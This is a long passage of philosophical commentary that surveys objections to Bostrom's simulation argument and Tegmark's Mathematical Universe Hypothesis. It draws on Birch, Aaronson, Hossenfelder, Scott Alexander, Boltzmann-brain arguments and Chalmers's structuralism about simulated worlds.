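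The first half of this reply depends on the wording of the third alternative. In the FAQ, it is that we are almost certainly living in a simulation. In the 2003 paper, it is that almost everyone with experiences like ours is living in one, which would not follow from our living in one ourselves. Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, points out that our simulators might need a computer the size of a galaxy to simulate a single person. There would then be very few simulated people, even if we were among them.

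Birch mainly objects that Bostrom is selectively sceptical. Bostrom trusts physics when he estimates how powerful computers could become. But his indifference principle applies only if we have no evidence about whether we are simulated, so he cannot let us count the sight of our hands as evidence that we have physical hands. Birch sees no reason to think that we know more about the limits of computation than about our own bodies.

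Birch argues that finding a powerful computer in our world would not show that the simulators' computers are at least as powerful, because simulators could fake it by giving one observer the experience of seeing it, without simulating the machine. A simulated person could safely infer only that at least one civilization is able to run at least one simulation.

Birch tests the two-case reply by changing Bostrom's DNA example. You hear that 60% of people carry a certain sequence, but only non-carriers are sure to hear the true figure. Birch sees no reason why your credence that you are a carrier should be at least 60%. Readers of the paper objected that it should. If the figure is true, the indifference principle gives 60%, and if it is false, you must be a carrier, because non-carriers always hear the true figure. Birch answered that hearing a true figure is some evidence that you are not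 a carrier.

He is right about this, and the effect can be large. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 people are carriers, and that only a tenth of the carriers hear the true figure, while all 400 non-carriers do. If you hear it, your credence that you are a carrier should be 60/460, or 13%. But Bostrom's numbers are much more lopsided. Suppose there are 10,000 simulated people for every unsimulated one, and only 1% of the simulated people see the true laws of physics. That 1% still outnumbers the unsimulated people by 100 to 1, so someone who sees the true laws has a 99% probability of being simulated. Simulators who wanted an accurate picture of their ancestors would presumably show the true laws to far more than 1%.

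Assuming that unsimulated people are not deceived about physics, we are in a simulation anyway if the laws we see are false. Bostrom's two-case reply therefore still works against Birch's example, provided that mature civilizations are common and many of them run ancestor-simulations. It does not work against the view that seeing a hand gives an unsimulated person evidence that a simulated person lacks. On that view, the indifference principle never applies, so the number of simulations does not affect the probability that we are simulated.

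The computer scientist Aaronson says in his 2024 blog post *On whether we’re living in a simulation* that the argument seems to undermine itself. Our descendants' computers will have to fit inside our universe, so the universes they simulate will presumably be smaller than ours, meaning that they take fewer bits and operations to describe. By the same reasoning, anyone who simulates us lives in a larger universe than the one we see. In that case they are not our descendants, and we can't use a forecast about our descendants to estimate how many simulations they run.

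This is a strong objection to simulations that include every star and atom. It is weaker against the crude simulations Bostrom has in mind, which could show their inhabitants a universe as large as the simulators' own while computing very little of it. Aaronson mentions this possibility but finds it "metaphysically confusing". Mathematics also does not require the simulating universe to be larger than the simulated one. Wolpert proves that a universe can simulate itself, computer included, if a Turing machine can compute the universe's evolution and the universe contains a computer able to run any program. That computer's memory must be able to grow without limit, and Wolpert does not claim that our universe meets these conditions.

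Bostrom allows that the simulators might be quite unlike us. He focuses on ancestor-simulations because his method is more solid there, and he says it is less clear whether an indifference principle applies across very different kinds of observer. If Aaronson is right about the larger universe, Bostrom has to rely on that less certain use of the principle.

Aaronson also complains that Bostrom starts at a base level that looks like our universe and considers only the simulations it might contain. Someone who does not know which level they are on should also consider the universes that might be simulating theirs. They would need a prior probability for each position in a chain of simulations, and could then update it on what they observe. Aaronson says he has no such prior, partly because of the infinities involved. To choose one, he would have to decide how much weight to give universes larger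 than ours, and Tegmark's measure problem is about how to assign such weights.

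## Criticisms of the Mathematical Universe Hypothesis

Most of Tegmark's critics reject the MUH's claim that the universe is a mathematical structure. Tegmark needs this claim to argue that a simulated universe exists whether or not anyone runs it. If the universe only has a mathematical structure, as a song has a melody, then a computer running the same structure could be a second thing that has it, and switching the computer on would add something to the world.

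### From description to identity

Aaronson, in *This review of Max Tegmark’s book also occurs infinitely often* (2014), accepts nearly everything that leads up to this claim. He agrees that the laws of physics hold as strictly as the rules of arithmetic. He thinks calling them mathematical is uninformative, because a gigantic list of everything that ever happens would be a mathematical description too, but he finds it remarkable that the laws are so simple and elegant. He is willing to say that the world is isomorphic to a mathematical structure, meaning that the two match element for element and relation for relation. He thinks anyone ready for a first-year science class should believe this much, and that believing it does not make someone a follower of Tegmark.

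Tegmark replies that if a mathematical structure matches the universe completely, the two are identical. He argues that a critic who rejects this must credit the universe with extra properties that nobody could observe, which would conflict with the philosopher of science Karl Popper's requirement that scientific claims be testable.

One dispute is whether two things with the same mathematical structure must be the same thing. Turning a coin over and leaving it alone are two actions that combine by the rules of Tegmark's two-element group, since turning it over twice is the same as leaving it alone. Flipping a light switch and leaving it alone combine by the same rules, yet a coin is not a light switch. Tegmark can answer that the coin and the switch differ in their many other relations, for instance to the wiring in the wall. On his view, a match implies identity only when it covers every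 relation, and only a whole universe has no relations to anything outside it.

Tegmark gave a similar answer to the astrophysicist Piet Hut in *On Math, Matter and Mind* (Hut, Alford and Tegmark, 2006), a dialogue that also included the physicist Mark Alford. Hut calls it a category mistake to say that the world is made of mathematics. He says that a particular chair exists and is distinct from chairs in general, but that he has never come across a particular triangle in that sense. Tegmark responds that the universe is a single structure that contains all particular objects. The chair is then particular because of its place in the structure. This explains the chair, but Hut could still ask what makes the universe itself particular. If the whole structure is something general, like a triangle, it could have several instances, and a simulation could be one of them.

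Alford complains that Tegmark has only changed the vocabulary. He thinks calling people "self-aware substructures" teaches us nothing new, just as we learn nothing by saying "I have few visual sensations" instead of "it is dark in here". He also doubts that physics is converging on final laws. As experiments become more expensive, a theory might survive only because nobody can afford to test it. Tegmark regards it as almost a tautology that nature obeys some fundamental laws, and says that if physicists never find them, the fault will lie with human minds.

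The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder made two further objections in a 2007 post on the physics blog Backreaction. Physicists can describe an electron by a wave function. If the electron is removed, they can still write down the wave function, but this does not bring the electron back. Tegmark would say that the structure exists elsewhere in the Level IV multiverse, but Hossenfelder finds this unhelpful because she wants to describe the reality around her.

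Hossenfelder also objects to the derivation of the MUH. Even if mathematics is free of human baggage, other things may be too. Tegmark's derivation works only if reality has a complete formal description, which the External Reality Hypothesis does not guarantee, because something could be independent of us without being fully describable. Hossenfelder suggests adding a fifth level, "Beyond Mathematics", to Tegmark's four, since our brains did not necessarily evolve to understand everything.

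Tegmark's appeal to observation also counts against his own position. A universe that is a mathematical structure would look the same from the inside as one that only has such a structure, so nothing we see favours the first over the second. Any evidence for the MUH has to come from what it implies about other universes and our place among them.

### What the hypothesis predicts

Tegmark predicts that physicists will find new mathematical regularities in nature, and that our universe is fairly typical of those that contain observers like us. If some measured quantity were highly atypical, he says, this would rule out the multiverse and the MUH with it. He recommends starting with the amounts of dark matter, dark energy and neutrinos, because physicists understand how these affect galaxy formation. By 2007, early tests suggested that all three amounts were rather typical of what an observer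 in a random stable solar system would measure, though he conceded that the tests made questionable assumptions.

These tests vary a few quantities and hold the rest of physics fixed, so a favorable result would support a much smaller multiverse just as well as Level IV. Testing Level IV itself would require a measure over all mathematical structures, which nobody has.

The prediction of further regularities is not distinctive either, since arbitrarily many other theories make it, as Hossenfelder points out in the comments under her post. Aaronson asks how scientists would recognise, or write a paper about, something that mathematics could not describe. He also accuses Tegmark of making the MUH fit whatever physicists find. Elegant laws of physics would count as evidence that the world is mathematical, while messy laws would be what we should expect if they were picked more or less at random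 from those that permit life. Aaronson concludes that the MUH is "basically devoid of content, as it stands".

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Highlights From The Comments On Tegmark's Mathematical Universe*, defends the hypothesis against readers who call it unfalsifiable. He says that no observation could refute either the theory that the Devil planted all the dinosaur fossils or the theory that he did not, and that people believe in dinosaurs because that is the simpler explanation. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats falsifiability as the only test, but it leaves open whether the hypothesis is simple. Tegmark's multiverse is simple to state but contains an immense number of universes, and critics disagree with him about which of these facts matters in judging its simplicity.

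Another of Alexander's readers argues that physics would have stopped if earlier scientists had believed the MUH. In 1930, for example, they could have said that neutrons and protons have similar masses because otherwise nobody would exist to ask. They would then have had no reason to look for the real explanation, that both consist of three light quarks. Alexander answers that universes with simple laws are more likely under the hypothesis, so its supporters should always look for a deeper law that explains several facts at once. This answer works only if the measure gives simpler universes more weight.

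The example that gives Aaronson's review its title connects the problem to simulations. If the digits of π behave like random ones, every finite string occurs among them infinitely often, including an encoding of your entire life. Someone who counts observers as Bostrom does might conclude that you are infinitely more likely to be living in π than anywhere else. Tegmark could reply that stating where in π your life occurs would typically take about as many digits as encoding the life itself, so π supplies none of the information. But this reply is again an argument about how to weight descriptions, and it does not follow from the claim that all structures exist.

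### Boltzmann brains

The MUH may also make a definite prediction that is false. The philosopher Nevin Climenhaga argues, in a comment that Alexander reprints, that it implies most observers are Boltzmann brains. Most possible universes have constants that prevent life from evolving, but they still contain particles, and on very rare occasions some of these will come together as a working brain. Because universes suited to life are so rare, Climenhaga expects these accidental brains to vastly outnumber evolved observers across all possible universes. Most of these brains would have jumbled experiences, so he counts our orderly experiences as evidence against the hypothesis.

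Alexander replies with a calculation whose inputs he calls "extremely made up". He assumes that a universe produces one Boltzmann brain every 10^500 years, that only one universe in 10^229 is suited to life, and that each suitable universe has 10 billion ordinary observers. Over 10 billion years, roughly the age of our universe, ordinary observers would then outnumber Boltzmann brains by about 10^271 to one.

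The result depends on counting observers only up to a finite time. On the same figures, Boltzmann brains equal ordinary observers in number if universes last about 10^281 years, and outnumber them if universes last longer. Alexander accepts that Boltzmann brains would eventually be the majority in a universe that lasts forever, but he treats this as a general paradox of infinity that also affects theories with only one universe. He is right that the problem is not unique to Tegmark's hypothesis, but his calculation does not solve it.

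Level IV adds a kind of Boltzmann brain that needs no particles, because if all mathematical structures exist, some consist only of a single deluded mind. *A relatively brief explanation of Boltzmann Brains*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks why orderly experiences should carry more weight than the far more numerous disorderly ones if all we know is that every structure exists. A measure that favours short descriptions might help, because a few laws can be described more briefly than the contents of a confused mind. It would help less with the Boltzmann brains Climenhaga discusses, since a universe with very simple laws can produce fluctuations for as long as it lasts. He doubts that any principled weighting avoids his conclusion.

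A common response to Boltzmann brains is that nobody can consistently believe they are one. *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* (Chalmers, 2024) follows Sean Carroll in calling the belief unstable. If you are a Boltzmann brain, your memories of physics are worthless, and they were your only reason for thinking that such brains exist. Chalmers considers this only a first step towards an answer. The philosopher John Pittard argues that the scientific evidence for huge numbers of Boltzmann brains could support scepticism even if it gives you no reason to think that you are one.

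In any case, the response does not help Tegmark much. Climenhaga argues that the MUH makes orderly experience very improbable, yet we have it. He does not claim that we are Boltzmann brains. If the only way to avoid this problem is to choose a measure that makes orderly experience common, then the choice of measure explains our orderly experience, rather than the MUH.

### The Computable Universe Hypothesis

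Tegmark's other large concession is about which structures exist. In the 2006 dialogue, Alford accused him of combining two incompatible views of mathematics. A Platonist believes that mathematical truths describe objects that exist independently of us, while a formalist believes that mathematics consists of the strings of symbols that rules produce. Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent system of rules strong enough for arithmetic can settle every arithmetical statement, so the two views cannot both be right. Tegmark called this objection "very interesting and subtle" and answered that perhaps only structures without undecidable statements exist physically.

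By 2007 he had turned this into the Computable Universe Hypothesis (CUH), which says that computable functions define the structure of our universe. For each relation in the structure, some program must give the correct answer for any elements after finitely many steps. The property of being prime meets this condition because a program can test whether any given number is prime. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. If a universe had "this program eventually stops" as one of its basic relations, it would contain facts that no finite computation could settle, and Tegmark suspects that such a universe is not properly defined.

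Gödel's theorem may not require this. The theorem limits what a list of axioms can prove. Many mathematicians think that statements about whole numbers are definitely true or false even when the usual axioms cannot settle them. Tegmark is stricter because he requires a structure to have an explicit definition, but someone who accepts the MUH could drop this requirement.

Tegmark sees some advantages in the CUH. Each computable structure has a finite description, so there are only as many of them as there are whole numbers. The multiverse of all computable structures is not itself computable, so it does not contain itself, which avoids the paradoxes of self-containing sets. He also hopes that a smaller multiverse will make it easier to define a measure.

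The price is that the CUH rules out nearly every successful theory in physics. These theories use real numbers for positions, field strengths and quantum amplitudes, and writing down a typical real number takes infinitely many digits. A program could never finish reading its input. Tegmark considers two ways out:

- Physics might use only algebraic numbers, which are the solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients. Programs can handle these exactly. But integrating an algebraic function can give a result that is not algebraic, and physicists need integration to solve their equations.
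- The continuum might be an approximation to something discrete, as the smooth equations for water are an approximation to the behaviour of molecules. Tegmark notes that nobody has measured anything to more than about 15 significant digits, and that no experiment has depended on a true continuum.

The second is more promising but remains a hope about future physics. The CUH also weakens Tegmark's original case for Level IV, which was that no unexplained line should separate the structures that exist physically from those that do not. He admits that the CUH may sound like surrendering the philosophical high ground, but he guesses that the excluded structures are illusions that were never well defined. Most mathematicians who work with the real numbers would disagree.

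The CUH requires only that the relations be computable, whereas a simulation computes a history. The CUH is easy to confuse with the claim that we live in a simulation because both connect the universe with computation. In the toy universe of five cells, it would be enough for there to be a program that checks whether any given cell and the two neighbours above it obey the XOR rule. The program could check the rows in any order, and nobody would have to run it.

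### The argument without the hypothesis

Someone who rejects the MUH might still doubt that a simulation has to run to contain people, because two more widely held views together suggest that a complete stored history could be enough. The first is that past, present and future are equally real. The second is structuralism about minds, which holds that having a mind depends only on having the right pattern of relations, whatever the parts are made of. Critics object that a record lacks the causal relations a mind needs.

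But without Level IV, a computer, or at least a disk, must still store the history, even if no program needs to run. This weaker argument therefore doesn't support the claim that simulators add nobody to the world. If anything, it makes Bostrom's simulated population larger, since the people in the simulators' archives might count along with those in the programs they run.

*The mathematical universe: the map that is the territory*, a 2010 LessWrong post, tries to reach Tegmark's full conclusion from ordinary materialism. The author imagines that an old 386 computer with an enormous hard drive is simulating our universe. Running the program slowly or with interruptions would make no difference to us, as Moravec had also argued, and running it on a million machines would not make us feel a million times as real. The author then asks why we should feel any less real if the number of machines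 dropped from one to zero. Just as two plus two is four even when nobody is adding, facts about what the simulated people feel would follow from the program even if nobody ran it. The author concludes that simulating a universe is more like looking through a window than building a house, and that the simulation argument "is dissolved".

The argument is weakest where it moves from one machine running the simulation to none. A slow or interrupted run is still a run, and a million identical runs still include one. The comparison with arithmetic shows that certain conditional statements are true, such as "if this program ran, the person in it would be in pain", but not that anybody is in pain. That conclusion requires the further claim that existing is nothing more than being possible. This is the central claim of the MUH, so the argument depends on Tegmark's hypothesis even though it does not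 start from it.

The first reader to comment on the post objected that the number of simulations affects how matter is arranged in the simulators' world, and that the simulators may care about this. Other people told the author that the argument persuaded them of the opposite conclusion, that if simulated people would feel real even with no computer, then nothing in a simulation could feel real. That would also defeat Bostrom's argument, because his simulations would contain nobody to count. His argument survives if running a simulation creates minds and the mere possibility of running it does not.

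### Chalmers on simulated worlds

Chalmers uses structuralism to defend a position close to this last one. *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (Chalmers, 2003) argues that people who have always lived in a simulation are not massively deceived. They are right when they say there is a table in the room, though they may be wrong about what it ultimately consists of, as people were before quantum mechanics. The table is made of bits at a level below its particles.

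Chalmers sets out the reasoning more formally in *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism*. He argues that claims about the physical world are equivalent to claims about structure. To say that something has mass, for instance, is to say that it has whatever property plays the role of mass in physics. A full simulation of the world contains the same structure, so the same physical claims are true in it. The philosopher Terry Horgan objects that we know space directly in experience, and that nothing in a computer has the spatial properties we experience. Chalmers replies in *The Simulation Hypothesis* (2024) by comparing space with colour. Science has shown that apples lack the simple, primitive redness they seem to have, but we still correctly call them red.

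Chalmers means something different by structure than Tegmark does. In the late 1920s, the mathematician Max Newman noticed that purely mathematical structure is too easy to find. For example, you can pair any twenty pebbles with the twenty cells in the table of the toy universe, then define relations among the pebbles that match those among the cells. Saying that the pebbles have this structure therefore means only that there are enough of them. Chalmers avoids this problem by including causes and laws in the structure that matters, which excludes pebbles on a beach because they do not cause one another to follow the XOR rule.

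Tegmark calls Newman's problem a "non-issue" because, on his view, the structure is the whole of reality and there are no underlying objects that could be arranged in other ways. Only someone who already accepts the MUH can give this answer. Everyone else needs something like Chalmers's causal structure, which a running computer has. When the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith suggested that a simulation would merely represent the electrical rhythms of a brain, Chalmers replied that the parts of the computer actually affect one another in the same pattern. On this form of structuralism, running a simulation can create people who would not otherwise have existed, as Bostrom's count requires.

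Chalmers also disagrees with the LessWrong author's view that it is meaningless to ask whether we live in a simulation. In his 2003 essay and again at the 2016 debate, he separated the claim that our world is computational from the claim that someone created it. Edward Fredkin and Stephen Wolfram have explored the idea that computation underlies physics without supposing that anyone built the computer. Many religious people believe that a being outside our space and time created our world, which need not be computational. The claim about creation concerns where our world came from, and it would be true or false even if a mathematical structure exactly like our world existed anyway.
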